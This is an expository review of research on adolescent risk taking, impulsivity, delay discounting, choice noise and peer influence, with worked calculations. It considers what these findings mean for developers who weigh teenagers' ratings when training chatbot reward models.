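Pfeifer and Allen's first objection was that too few studies had connected the development of either brain system with what adolescents do in real life. Strang and colleagues agreed, but said that the same was true of brain imaging in general, and that being untested did not make the models inaccurate. In their example, researchers would need about 60 participants for an 80% chance of detecting even a correlation of 0.5 between brain activity and behaviour at a strict threshold. Developmental studies almost always scanned fewer than 40 people per age group.

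That is a fair defence against anyone who thinks the model has been refuted, but a developer who wants to discount teenagers' ratings needs evidence that the model is right. One team looked for the link directly by scanning 33 people three times between childhood and young adulthood. Some showed no mismatch between the two systems, and the size of the mismatch was unrelated to the risks participants remembered taking as adolescents. But a sample of 33 could easily miss a modest correlation, and people may not remember their teenage years accurately.

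Pfeifer and Allen also pointed out that activity in the reward system sometimes accompanies healthy behaviour, and that activity in the control system sometimes accompanies unhealthy behaviour. Strang and colleagues replied that the model had never implied that reward seeking was bad. They argued that the same sensitivity to reward could lead one teenager to drugs and another to work harder for money, admiration or good grades.

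This reply saves the model but makes it somewhat less useful for interpreting ratings. A student who craves good grades might choose the explanation because it will help in the exam, while a classmate who craves a free evening might choose the essay. Both are sensitive to reward, but that sensitivity leads them to opposite ratings. To predict which answer teenagers will favour, a developer would need to know what they find rewarding, which the model doesn't specify.

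The third objection was that two curves oversimplify brain development. Strang and colleagues accepted this, but argued that a simplified model was still useful for generating testable hypotheses, especially as Pfeifer and Allen had offered no alternative. They also denied that the model predicts a steady increase in prefrontal activity with age. Adolescents should show less activity than adults on tasks that measure how readily people use control, and more on tasks that measure how efficiently they use it. Strang and colleagues admitted that it is difficult to decide which of these a task measures. Unless researchers decide this before they see the scans, they can interpret almost any result as a sign of immaturity.

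### Risks that peak after 15

In many areas of life, 15-year-olds don't take the most risks, although one might expect them to if the gap between reward and control is widest at about that age. *Examining the link between adolescent brain development and risk taking* (Willoughby, Good and colleagues, 2013) describes a study that followed 4,412 Canadian students through high school. Drinking, smoking, marijuana use, hard drug use and delinquency all increased gradually and were highest in grade 12, at age 17 or 18. A separate sample of more than 1,000 university students drank even more often and more heavily. This is hard to reconcile with the model, because people who go to university tend to have been less impulsive at school than classmates who don't.

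Willoughby and colleagues also think researchers exaggerate the danger of adolescence. Deaths from injury, suicide and homicide rise sharply after childhood, but in the North American figures they cite, about 99.96% of 15- to 19-year-olds survived the year.

Shulman and colleagues reply that the model describes an inclination to take risks, which people can act on only if they have the opportunity. A 21-year-old can buy alcohol, drive to a casino and stay out all night, but most 15-year-olds can't. They predict that if 15-year-olds could legally do these things, they would crash, binge drink and gamble more than people in their early twenties. The reply is plausible, but the prediction is hard to test directly because governments are unlikely to let 15-year-olds do these things.

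In a study by Shulman and Cauffman that Willoughby and colleagues cite, 282 people aged 10 to 30 gave quick, intuitive assessments of risky behaviour, and attitudes were most favourable at ages 20 and 21. This result is harder to explain by opportunity, because people can give an opinion about a risk without having the chance to take it. Older participants may have had more good experiences of taking risks, but the result still suggests that fast judgments are not necessarily most reckless at 15.

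Chatbots could provide a better test of the opportunity argument than cars or alcohol, because a 15-year-old can press thumbs-up as easily as a 25-year-old. If the gap makes middle adolescents unusually drawn to immediate rewards, their feedback should show it without the legal and financial barriers that complicate other data. The comparison would work only if both groups saw the same answers, and they might not if a company gave minors a more restricted version.

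### Exploration and experience

In *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*, Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017) accept that sensation seeking peaks in adolescence but deny that it reflects a general failure of control. In their Life-span Wisdom Model, exploration rises in adolescence and then declines. Executive function, which includes holding information in mind and restraining automatic responses, peaks in late adolescence or early adulthood and then declines, while experience accumulates throughout life. According to the model, teenagers try risky things partly because they don't yet know what will happen and learn by trying.

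Romer and colleagues divide risk taking into three kinds. Acting without thinking peaks early in adolescence, but occurs mostly in young people who already had weak self-control as children. Risk taking when people know the odds declines from childhood onwards. Risk taking under ambiguity, when people do not know the odds, is the only kind that may peak in adolescence among young people in general.

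An experiment by Tymula and colleagues illustrates the difference between the last two. Participants chose between a certain $5 and a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $50. Adolescents gambled less than adults when they knew the odds and more when they didn't. Shulman and colleagues count this in favour of the dual-systems model, because people seldom know the odds in real life. Romer and colleagues count it in favour of their own model, because the adults disliked unknown odds so much that they accepted much lower expected winnings. The adolescents' choices were more rational by the usual economic standard of maximising expected value.

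Other evidence fits poorly with weak control. People who seek more sensation tend to have better working memory, and in one longitudinal study working memory predicted later sensation seeking even after the researchers adjusted for age. American surveys since 1975 show that adolescents used less of a drug in years when more of them considered it dangerous. The correlation between use and perceived risk was −0.83 for alcohol, −0.80 for cigarettes and −0.63 for marijuana. These figures compare whole years, so they don't prove that individual teenagers weighed the risks, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that information about danger makes no difference.

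In feedback data, exploration would look like a temporary preference for the unfamiliar. A student might choose an answer in the form of a rap because they have never seen one, and be tired of raps a week later. A reward model trained on the first week's choices would predict that teenagers like raps. But exploration may affect what teenagers ask more than how they rate answers, because a student who sees two answers side by side can read both and has less to discover by picking the strange one. By contrast, when a student tries ten chatbot personalities in an evening, most of the visits in the usage records may reflect only curiosity.

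Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory distinguishes verbatim reasoning, which works with exact details, from gist reasoning, which works with the basic meaning of a situation. As people gain experience, they rely more on gist. A teenager might reason that the chance of catching HIV from having unprotected sex once is low and the benefit is high, while an adult simply thinks it is a bad idea. Similarly, a 15-year-old might compare two answers about medication point by point and pick the more thorough one, while an experienced adult would reject any answer that guesses at a dose.

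Romer and colleagues point out that the same shift occurs when novices become experts in a field. A 15-year-old who has been programming for three years may therefore be a better judge of code than a 50-year-old who has never tried it. They also warn against idealising adults, because gist reasoning produces predictable biases even in experts. If their theory is right, a developer should consider a rater's knowledge of the subject before their age.

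### Control when it seems worthwhile

In some tasks, rewards improve adolescents' self-control. In one, people must look away from a light that suddenly appears, and several studies have found that incentives raise adolescents' performance to adult levels. Shulman and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the dual-systems model, which predicts trouble only when pursuing a reward conflicts with self-control. When the reward is for self-control itself, responding strongly to rewards helps adolescents perform well.

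*Risk, Cognitive Control, and Adolescence* challenges these models more directly. The researchers tested how rewards affected risk taking and cognitive control in 90 adolescents aged 13 to 16 and 96 adults aged 18 to 35. In one of the risk tasks, rewards made the adolescents more cautious. In the control tasks, rewards changed how quickly participants responded but not how efficiently they exercised control. If rewards simply excited a reckless system that adolescents could not restrain, they should have increased risk taking.

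The result came from only one of the risk tasks, and perhaps the reward made the adolescents think the task was worth taking seriously. Even so, a developer who paid teenagers to rate answers could not assume that the money would make them careless. The effect would probably depend on whether the developer paid for accuracy or for the number of ratings.

Some researchers go further and treat the use of self-control as a choice. *Modernizing Conceptions of Valuation and Cognitive-Control Deployment in Adolescent Risk Taking* applies the expected value of control model, in which people exert mental effort when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Under this model, risk taking can be strategic and controlled, as when a teenager spends a week planning how to sneak out to a concert. *The moderating role of legal emotions* (2025) describes risk and control as separate dimensions.

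Suppose that careful checking would raise a student's chance of picking the better of two chemistry answers from 70% to 95%, and that the student finds the effort as unpleasant as losing 1.5 points. If picking the better answer is worth 4 points, checking gains only 1 point on average, and the student skips it. If the answer is going into graded homework and picking the better one is worth 10 points, checking gains 2.5 points on average, and the student does it. A developer would estimate a different β from the ratings in each case, even though the student's ability is the same. Raters of any age have little reason to make an effort when pressing a thumbs-up button does nothing for them.

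This account also offers a different explanation for age differences. Adolescents may take a risk because their control is immature, or because they value something, such as a friend's approval, more than adults do. Immature control would be a reason to correct their choices, but a difference in values might not be. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that researchers can't tell these explanations apart by observing the choices alone. They would have to vary the stakes or the effort and see whether the choices changed.

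### Testing for the gap

Most studies of the dual-systems model have measured either reward seeking or self-control, although the theory is about the relationship between them. Shulman and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that nobody had yet comprehensively tested their joint effects. Only one imaging study they reviewed, which used a driving game, had found both higher activity in the reward system and lower activity in the control system during the same risky task.

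They did report unpublished data from 283 people aged 10 to 30, in which sensation seeking and impulse control were equally good predictors of self-reported risk taking. In units of standard deviations, and leaving out the adjustments for age and sex, the result was:

predicted risk = 0.21 × sensation seeking − 0.21 × impulse control

This is the same as 0.21 times the difference between the two. In this equation, the gap between the systems therefore adds no predictive power beyond the two traits taken separately. The weights are also the same for a 15-year-old and a 28-year-old, so the equation would fit equally well if some people of every age were reckless or if adolescents were going through a phase. *Mind the gap* (2019), a review of how to test these theories statistically, identifies the imbalance between the two systems as the common core of these theories. To support this imbalance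 as an explanation of adolescence in particular, researchers need to show that the gap widens and then closes within the same people.

Meeus, Vollebergh and colleagues (2021) looked for this in *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk*. They used data from 7,558 Americans who had been interviewed every two years for some period between the ages of 12 and 25. Three questions measured impulse control and three measured sensation seeking, with statements such as "I enjoy taking risks". The researchers then used a statistical method to group participants whose scores changed in similar ways.

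None of the three groups followed the path that either model predicts. In one, with 31% of participants, sensation seeking was higher than impulse control at every age. In the fitted curves, the gap was about 0.76 points on a four-point scale at age 12 or 13, 0.59 at 16 or 17, and 0.17 at 24 or 25, so it shrank steadily instead of peaking in the middle. In a second group, impulse control was higher at every age. In a third, with 37%, the two were roughly equal until middle adolescence, after which impulse control was higher.

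The models did better at predicting who would take risks. The group with higher sensation seeking smoked, drank and used marijuana the most, though Meeus and colleagues note that this could simply be because its members scored high on one trait and low on the other.

This is the strongest evidence against treating the imbalance as a normal stage of adolescence, but it has weaknesses. Sensation seeking and impulse control are measured with different questions, so it is not obvious that a score of 3 on the first and 2 on the second makes sensation seeking the stronger trait. Rewording a question could change the size of the gap. About a quarter of the participants answered at only one age. A defender of the dual-systems model could also say that a questionnaire answered calmly doesn't measure what happens when a teenager is excited.

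If Meeus and colleagues are right, age is a poor way to find biased raters. Excluding everyone under 18 would remove adolescents, a large majority of whom have self-control at least as strong as their sensation seeking. It would also keep the 18- to 25-year-olds whose sensation seeking is still stronger than their self-control.

Recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *Socioemotional and Executive Control Mismatch in Adolescence and Risks for Initiating Drinking* (2025) supports the dual-systems model with nine years of brain scans, psychological tests and reports of behaviour. Adolescents whose two systems developed out of step were more likely to start drinking heavily. Heavy drinking was then associated with weaker control and further changes in the socioemotional system, so part of the mismatch in older drinkers may result from drinking. The study provides the kind of link between brain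 and behaviour that Pfeifer and Allen had found missing, but the behaviour is heavy drinking, which is very different from choosing between two paragraphs.

Evidence on puberty supports the model's claim about self-control better than its claim about risk and reward. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* (2025), a systematic review, found almost no effect of puberty on self-control in unemotional tasks. This agrees with Steinberg's view that control develops independently of puberty. The model also implies that puberty should affect decisions about risk and reward, but the results on those decisions were inconsistent, perhaps because the studies used such different measures.

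Researchers continue to use and qualify the model. *Shared and Unique Patterns of Dysregulated Dual Systems* (2026) applies it to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and to excessive video gaming, which resembles chatbot use more closely than drinking does. *Are neural and behavioural measures of cognitive control associated with adaptive and maladaptive risk-taking in adolescence and young adulthood?* (2026) cites the large variation among adolescents as a sign that factors other than age also matter. *Neurodevelopmental justice* (2026), a paper on criminal responsibility, stresses that differences in brain maturation do not translate directly into differences in behaviour.

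### From an average to one student's rating

Even if the dual-systems model were entirely correct, it would only describe averages. If adults' self-control were half a standard deviation better than 15-year-olds', and scores in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen 15-year-old would still have better self-control than a randomly chosen adult about 36% of the time. Romer and colleagues describe this kind of overlap in a large imaging study of people aged 8 to 22, in which working memory varied much more between individuals than with age, and many older adolescents did better than the average young adult.

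A group average can still be useful when a developer knows nothing else about a rater. Insurers charge young drivers more without knowing how each one drives, but they have records of crashes, which are what they want to predict. A developer who used the dual-systems model to discount an adolescent's rating would be using data on gambling and drinking to predict how well someone compares explanations of photosynthesis, and no study has measured how closely these are related.

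Someone who rates an answer usually faces no danger, wins no prize, and can often take as long as they like. Shulman and colleagues expect adolescents to judge much as adults do in similar conditions, and they say explicitly that the dual-systems model does not imply that adolescents are generally incompetent decision makers. There is most reason to doubt adolescents' ratings when the answer is itself an immediate reward, such as flattery or a finished essay, though adults may find those tempting too.

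A bias does not show that a particular judgment is wrong, either. A student who is biased toward jokes may choose the funnier of two explanations when it is also the more accurate one. Someone has to check the explanations to find out whether it is, and knowing the student's age does not help with that.

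## Experiments on impulsivity, choice noise and reasoning by age

In most laboratory tasks, adolescents are a little more impulsive and make slightly noisier choices than adults in their late twenties. These gaps are small compared with the differences among people of the same age, and some disappear or reverse when the task changes.

### Impulsivity and sensation seeking from 10 to 30

Researchers had often conflated impulsivity with sensation seeking. In *Age Differences in Sensation Seeking and Impulsivity*, Steinberg, Albert and colleagues (2008) measured them separately, using questionnaires and behavioural tasks with 935 people aged 10 to 30. Sensation seeking rose between ages 10 and 15 and then fell or held steady, while impulsivity declined steadily from age 10 onwards.

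Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues (2017), in *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking*, made a similar comparison with 5,105 people in 11 countries, using three measures of each trait. For sensation seeking, they used a questionnaire, the card game with winning and losing decks, and a driving game in which players hurried to a party through 20 traffic lights. Stopping at a yellow light delayed players by three seconds, and crashing delayed them by about six. For self-regulation, participants named the ink colour of a word for a different colour, such as "BLUE" in yellow letters, answered questions about how much they planned ahead, and solved puzzles by moving coloured balls between rods. The researchers timed how long people waited before their first move on the hardest puzzles, because an impulsive person tends to start before having a plan.

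In the multinational study, sensation seeking peaked at 19, and self-regulation levelled off between 23 and 26. The 2008 study found that sensation seeking peaked at about 15, so the timing evidently depends on the sample and the measure. Even within the multinational study, risky driving peaked before 19 and performance in the card game peaked after 19.

The pattern also varied by country. Sensation seeking rose and then fell in seven of the 11 countries, rose throughout in Jordan, and showed no age trend in Sweden, Colombia or Cyprus. Self-regulation did not reliably improve with age in Jordan or India. Steinberg and colleagues find the similarities far more striking than these exceptions, and with only 300 to 550 people per country, they could easily have missed a modest trend. Still, a company that applied an age correction estimated from American teenagers to teenagers in Jordan might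 be correcting for a difference that does not exist there.

Executive function, which includes working memory, seems to mature earlier. Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023), in *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, found rapid improvement from ages 10 to 15 and adult levels by 18 to 20. The analysis covered 23 measures from more than 10,000 people aged 8 to 35, according to the Masonic Institute for the Developing Brain. The later plateau in the multinational study is consistent with this, because its self-regulation score included the planning questionnaire, on which people kept improving into their late twenties.

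In executive function, a 17-year-old is much closer to an adult than to a 13-year-old, so a developer who groups everyone from 13 to 17 together would average over a good deal of development. But scores at those two ages may not be quite comparable. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function* followed Chinese students aged 10 to 18 and found that inhibition and switching between tasks behaved as separate abilities from age 11 to about 15, then merged into one.

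### Less now or more later

Impatience matters more for a reward model than general impulsivity does, because it pushes choices in a definite direction. Psychologists measure it by asking people to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. They vary the amounts until the two seem equally attractive, and often summarise the answers with this formula:

value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

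Someone who is indifferent between €40 today and €50 in a month has a k of 0.25 per month. The formula predicts that the same person values €50 in six months at €20 today. A higher k means steeper delay discounting.

In an invented example, a finished essay is worth 2 points to a student tonight, and an explanation will be worth 3 points in an exam next month. A student with a k of 0.25 values the explanation at 2.4 points today and picks the explanation. A student with a k of 0.75 values it at 1.7 points and, if the choices contain no noise, picks the essay every time.

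Steinberg and colleagues (2009) studied delay discounting in 935 people aged 10 to 30. Younger adolescents were more willing than people aged 16 and over to accept a smaller reward that came sooner, and they described themselves as less concerned about the future. *Age and educational track influence adolescent discounting of delayed rewards* (Lee, de Groot and colleagues, 2013) found the same trend among 622 Dutch students aged 12 to 17. The students chose between a smaller sum immediately and €50 after a week, a month or six months, and older students chose to wait more often. The change with age also depended on whether a student was in a higher or lower educational track, so a single age correction would fit some schools better than others.

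The result reversed in an experiment where people had to sit through the delays. Scheres, Tontsch and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal reward discounting in children, adolescents, and emerging adults*, compared 39 children aged 6 to 12, 28 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 55 adults aged 18 or 19. The adolescents chose to wait for the large reward more often than either other group, and so came closest to earning as much as possible. One explanation the researchers offer is that the adolescents badly wanted the money and controlled themselves to get it.

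This was a small study, and its adults had barely left adolescence, so it is weak evidence that teenagers are more patient than adults in general. It does show that people who are impatient about delays of a month can still be patient about delays of a few minutes. Reading a long answer takes a student minutes, whereas the benefit of learning to write an essay comes weeks later. Teenagers could therefore judge long answers quite fairly and still favour answers that do their homework for them.

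### How a learning game measures noise

An observer can't tell whether a choice is a mistake without knowing what the person values. Psychologists address this with experiments in which people learn what each option is worth. Participants choose repeatedly between two unfamiliar symbols, one of which wins money more often.

A simple model of the player keeps a running value for each symbol and moves it part of the way towards each new outcome. The learning rate is the fraction of the distance it moves. Suppose both symbols start at 0, a win counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.3. After one win on the first symbol, its value is 0.3. A second win adds three tenths of the remaining 0.7 and takes it to 0.51, while the other symbol stays at 0.

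The model then predicts the next choice with the formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses for pairs of answers. The player picks the better symbol 62% of the time if β is 1 and 93% of the time if β is 5. A computer searches for the learning rate and β that best fit the player's recorded choices, usually also considering which values were plausible beforehand.

The names for β are confusing. Many psychologists call it the inverse temperature, by analogy with metals, whose atoms move more randomly when hot, so a higher value means less noise. Topel, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting the unexpected*, call the same quantity "decision temperature", although a high temperature would suggest more noise. Anyone comparing papers has to check whether a higher value means more noise or less.

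### Less noise with age, but not less bias

Chierchia, Soukupová and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence*, gave a game of this kind to 77 people aged 11 to 32, all but four of them female. Each person made 96 choices across four pairs of symbols. After every choice, the screen showed the result for the chosen symbol and the result the other symbol would have given. In two of the pairs, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the third, the chances of winning were 83% and 17%, and they swapped halfway through. In the fourth, both symbols won half the time.

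Older players picked the better symbol more often, and their choices were less noisy. The rank correlation between age and β was 0.4. If the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, the older of two randomly chosen players would make less noisy choices about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if age and noise were unrelated.

Haste does not seem to explain this, because decision times did not differ by age overall and younger players spent longer looking at the results. Older players did worse in the first three choices after the odds swapped, apparently because they had learned the old odds more thoroughly, but they then recovered faster.

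The researchers had also expected confirmation bias to grow with age. People of all ages learned more from results that confirmed their choice than from results that contradicted it. The average difference between the two learning rates was 0.27 for adolescents and 0.39 for adults, but across the sample it had almost no relationship with age. If ratings of AI answers followed the same pattern, teenagers' labels would mainly be less informative than adults', and collecting more of them would help.

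That conclusion depends on separating noise from bias, which is difficult even in a game with known odds. In simulations, Chierchia and colleagues found that changes in β and changes in confirmation bias could often produce similar behaviour. Their model also fitted younger players less well. Some of the apparent noise in an 11-year-old's choices may therefore come from a strategy that the model doesn't include.

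Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues (2024), in *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood*, asked whether people whose choices are noisy in one game also make noisy choices in others. They analysed data from 93 people aged 12 to 42, 37 of them 18 or younger. In the main game, players saw one of eight cues for 1.3 seconds and had to press left, press right or do nothing. Some cues offered a chance of reward and others carried a risk of loss. Players learned the correct responses by trial and error over 320 turns, although the feedback was misleading a fifth of the time. In the second game, the odds reversed during play. In the third, a first choice usually led to one of two further choices, so good players had to think a step ahead.

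The model that fitted the main game best had separate noise estimates for good and bad outcomes. Noise for good outcomes decreased with age, and the rank correlation between age and consistency was 0.24. By the same calculation as before, the older of two randomly chosen players would be the less noisy one about 58% of the time. Noise for bad outcomes did not change with age. Players with less noise for bad outcomes performed worse, perhaps because they reacted too strongly to misleading losses.

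Older players were also more inclined to press a button when a reward was on offer and to hold back when they risked a loss, even when this was the wrong response. The adults in this game were therefore less noisy but more biased than the adolescents. This is only one kind of bias, and it has little to do with finished essays, but it is evidence against assuming that maturity reduces noise and bias together.

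People with less noise for good outcomes in the main game also tended to have less noise in the other two, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.52. Learning rates had almost no correlation across games. A player's noise in one game was therefore a better guide to their noise in another than their age was. A few test questions would probably tell a developer more about how consistent a particular rater is than the rater's age would.

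Scholz and colleagues also calculated that noise could statistically account for about 84% of the relationship between age and accuracy in the main game, and up to 44% of the relationship between age and thinking ahead in the third. The 84% figure is unsurprising, since noisy players score badly almost by definition, but the 44% figure is more interesting because it links different games. The researchers tested each person at only one age, so they could not show that a fall in noise causes better planning. They also excluded five people who failed a basic performance check. Feedback from a public chatbot includes ratings from such people, whatever their age, unless the company filters them out.

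### When apparent noise is exploration

In their review *Developmental Changes in Learning* (2017), Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger report that adolescents made noisier choices than adults in a game with reversing odds and in a gambling game. They add that ordinary tasks and models don't show whether such choices are random or exploratory. For example, a player who picks the symbol with the lower value may be careless, or may want to find out whether it has improved.

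The difference between random errors and deliberate exploration matters to developers because collecting more labels averages out the errors but not the exploration, which favours whichever option the person knows less about. Experiments can separate the two by varying how many choices remain. On the last turn of a game, the player can't use new information, so picking the apparently worse option must be a mistake or a whim. With 20 turns left, the player could be picking it to learn more about it.

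Jepma, Schaaf and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, found a likely reason why adolescents explore more than adults. They compared 25 adolescents aged 12 to 15 with 35 adults in two tasks. In one, participants saw a series of numbers that varied around a fixed average, and guessed the average before each new number appeared. After ten numbers, an eleventh should hardly change the guess. Adolescents kept changing their guesses more than adults did, as if the average were drifting, even though the researchers had explained how the task worked.

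In the other task, the same people chose repeatedly between two sources of points. Adolescents more often picked the source that had yielded less so far, and they were slower to settle on the better one. Participants who behaved in the guessing task as though the world was changing also explored more in this one, and that tendency statistically accounted for the age difference in exploration. Continuing to check the other option is reasonable for someone who believes that things change quickly.

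The 15-year-olds used about the same learning rates as adults in the guessing task, which suggests that the difference fades during the early teens, though there were too few participants of each age to be sure. Jepma and colleagues warn that a low β can reflect anything the model fails to explain. A developer who estimates β from teenagers' ratings would have the same problem if the reward model left out something teenagers care about, such as whether an answer sounds condescending.

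### Calm reasoning and consistent choices

Shulman and colleagues' view that calm adolescents judge much as adults do fits a 2019 study by Icenogle and colleagues, which found that cognitive capacity reached adult levels years before self-restraint did. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* summarises their finding this way: cognitive abilities reach adult levels at about 16, and psychosocial maturity follows only in the twenties. Psychosocial maturity here includes impulse control, concern for the future and resistance to peer influence.

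Icenogle's team used data from the multinational project described above, so the two papers are not independent evidence that self-restraint matures late. The gap between the two ages also depends on the tests used. Adolescents would reach adult scores early on an easy memory test, but might not on a difficult one. Still, comparing two written explanations seems more like taking the cognitive tests than playing a driving game, at least for a student who has time to read both.

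Experiments on risk taking gave similar results. A 2015 meta-analysis by Defoe and colleagues found that adolescents took more risks than adults, with a Hedges' g of 0.37. This measure is the difference between group averages in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The difference from adults was clearest in "hot" tasks, where players immediately see what they have won or lost. But adolescents took no more risks than children, and early adolescents took slightly more than older ones, with a g of 0.15. Neither result fits the idea that risk taking peaks in the middle teens. Defoe and colleagues suggest that teenagers take more risks than children in real life partly because they have more opportunities.

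In 2001, the economists Harbaugh, Krause and Berry tested whether young people's preferences are consistent when they can see exactly what they are choosing, which none of the learning games tests. They asked children aged about 7 and 11, and a group of undergraduates, to choose repeatedly from small menus of snacks and drinks. They then checked whether any stable ranking could explain each person's choices, or whether the choices formed a cycle.

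The 7-year-olds contradicted themselves fairly often, though less than if they had chosen at random. The 11-year-olds were about as consistent as the undergraduates. The study included no 13- to 17-year-olds, but a temporary loss of consistency in the mid-teens seems unlikely if children reach an adult level by 11.

This is better evidence about ratings than the symbol games are, because a student comparing two answers also has both in view and doesn't have to learn their values by trial and error. But children know what crisps taste like, whereas a student may not know whether an account of photosynthesis is correct. A child who always took the most sugar would also pass the test perfectly, so passing it doesn't rule out bias.

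### How much the age groups overlap

The calculation below uses the averages and spreads in the multinational study to estimate how often an individual adolescent does better than an individual adult. It compares participants aged 14 or 15 with those aged 26 to 30, about 650 people in each group. It assumes that scores follow bell curves and does not adjust for differences in education or intelligence.

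| Measure | Average at 14–15 | Average at 26–30 | Gap in standard deviations | Chance that a random adolescent does better than a random adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before starting a hard puzzle | 5.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds | 0.29 | 42% |
| Traffic lights run in the driving game | 45% | 39% | 0.27 | 42% |
| Self-reported planning, out of 100 | 68 | 74 | 0.22 | 44% |
| Ink colours named correctly despite a conflicting word | 91% | 92% | 0.16 | 46% |

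"Better" here means waiting longer, running fewer lights, planning more or naming more colours correctly. If age were unrelated to performance, every figure in the last column would be 50%. A bell curve fits waiting times poorly because a few people wait a very long time, but using a curve with a long tail only changes the figure from 42% to 40%.

Age is therefore a poor way to select patient raters. If a developer gave the puzzles to equal numbers from both groups and kept the half who waited longest, about 44% of those kept would be 14 or 15.

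Random measurement error adds to the spread of scores within each group, which makes groups look more alike than they are. The planning questionnaire had only six items and a reliability of 0.63, where 1 would mean no random error. Correcting for this raises the gap between groups on this questionnaire from 0.22 to about 0.27 standard deviations, which is still small.

A combination of tests can distinguish ages much better than any single test. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* used tests of inhibition, risky decisions and emotional processing to estimate the ages of 141 young people, each assessed three times between the ages of 11 and 18. The estimates correlated at 0.71 with true age and were typically within about ten months of it. So adolescents change measurably, and by more than the overlap between ages on single tasks suggests. But a company could not collect that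 much information from a thumbs-up button, and an index that estimates age well does not necessarily identify careful raters.

### From card games to chatbot ratings

Different measures of what is supposedly the same trait are very weakly correlated. In the multinational study, the time that people waited before starting a puzzle had a correlation of 0.08 with how much they said they planned ahead. Of two random participants, the one who waited longer would also report more planning about 53% of the time. Accuracy at naming colours had a correlation of 0.04 with reported planning. For sensation seeking, the questionnaire had correlations of 0.03 with the card game and 0.07 with the driving game.

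The tasks also barely correlated with each other, so inaccurate self-description is not the only problem. The correlation was 0.07 between the puzzles and the colour naming, and 0.04 between the card game and the driving game. Questionnaires did correlate with other questionnaires, with a correlation of 0.50 between the planning scale and a similar scale about thinking ahead.

Steinberg and colleagues expected weak correlations and regard "self-regulation" and "sensation seeking" as convenient labels for groups of related abilities and tendencies. Such labels are reasonable for describing how thousands of people change with age, since errors cancel out in a large average, but they are much less useful for predicting what one person will do in a new situation. A teenager's performance on a puzzle only weakly predicts how they handle a different laboratory task an hour later, so it probably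 predicts even less well how they rate a chatbot.

Choice noise looks more promising, because the correlations across games were around 0.5. But all those games involved learning from wins and losses, and the researchers analysed them with similar models. Scholz and colleagues cite work by Findling and colleagues suggesting that most apparently poor choices in such games arise while people are updating their estimates of each option's value, before they choose. Someone comparing two answers side by side has no such estimates to update. If adolescents' extra noise comes mainly from that step, much of it could disappear when they rate answers.

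Unlike a card game, rating an answer requires a student to read perhaps 300 words, know enough biology to spot an error, and decide whether accuracy matters more than clarity. Knowledge and reading skill both improve during secondary school, so the age gap might be larger in ratings than in card games for reasons unrelated to impulsivity. Chierchia and colleagues also cite evidence that adolescents are less certain than adults about what they prefer, which would make their ratings less stable even if they read every word.

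Laboratory studies also usually test people once or a few times, under controlled conditions. In Big Think's *At what age do adolescents and teenagers begin to think like adults?*, Tervo-Clemmens suggests that brain development in the twenties may reduce how much people vary from day to day or between settings, which computerised tasks do not capture well. A 16-year-old who matches an adult in a scheduled session might still rate the same explanation of photosynthesis quite differently on a quiet Sunday than at midnight before a quiz.

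## Experiments on adolescents' choices when peers are present

In experiments, peers who only watch have little average effect on how many risks an adolescent takes, but peers who reveal what they would do have a larger effect. A thumbs-up from a student who is alone may therefore mean something different from one given after 40 classmates have liked the same answer, even if the developer stores the two identically.

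### Two driving games

The idea that teenagers become reckless around their peers comes largely from Gardner and Steinberg's *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005). They tested 306 people in three age groups (13 to 16, 18 to 22, and 24 or older). Each person filled in two questionnaires about risk and played a driving game, alone or with two others of the same age. The player had to drive as far as possible along a course where a wall could appear without warning.

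*Peer Influences on Adolescent Decision Making* (Albert, Chein and Steinberg, 2013) describes a driving game in which players of all ages took similar risks when they were alone. With peers in the room, the youngest group scored twice as high on an index of risky driving, the middle group scored about 50% higher and the adults' scores did not change.

Chein, Albert and colleagues (2011), in *Peers Increase Adolescent Risk Taking by Enhancing Activity in the Brain’s Reward Circuitry*, scanned the brains of 40 people: 14 adolescents aged 14 to 18, 14 young adults aged 19 to 22 and 12 adults aged 24 to 29. In the scanner, each participant played a driving game with a series of traffic lights, half the time alone and half the time while two friends they had brought watched on a monitor next door. The friends said over the intercom that they could see the game and had predicted how the player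 would do, but the researchers told them not to say anything meant to sway the player.

Only the adolescents ran significantly more yellow lights when their friends were watching. Regions of their brains that respond to reward also became more active, as the dual-systems model predicts. But showing that friends affect adolescents more than adults requires comparing the size of the change in each group, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). With 14 adolescents, the experiment was too small to determine whether friends affect them more.

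Albert and colleagues also describe experiments on delay discounting, which is closer to the choice between a finished essay and an explanation. People aged 18 and 19 showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards when two peers were present. In a follow-up experiment, late adolescents did the same when they merely believed an anonymous peer in the next room was watching. If 15-year-olds react the same way, an audience could bias their ratings towards the finished essay.

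### An average that hides opposite effects

*Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (Powers and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 186 effects from 53 reports, with more than 5,000 participants. Adolescents took more risks when peers observed them, but the average difference was small (Hedges' g = 0.16). If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen observed adolescent would take more risks than a randomly chosen unobserved one about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% if observation made no difference.

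The effects also varied widely. About 83% of the variation in the results reflected real differences between effects rather than sampling error. Powers and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects, τ², at 0.078, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.28. If the true effects follow a bell curve too, about 95% of them should lie in this range:

0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.28, or roughly −0.39 to 0.71

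On this calculation, which treats the average as exactly known, an audience makes adolescents more cautious in about 28% of cases and increases their risk taking by more than half a standard deviation in about 11%. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular setting.

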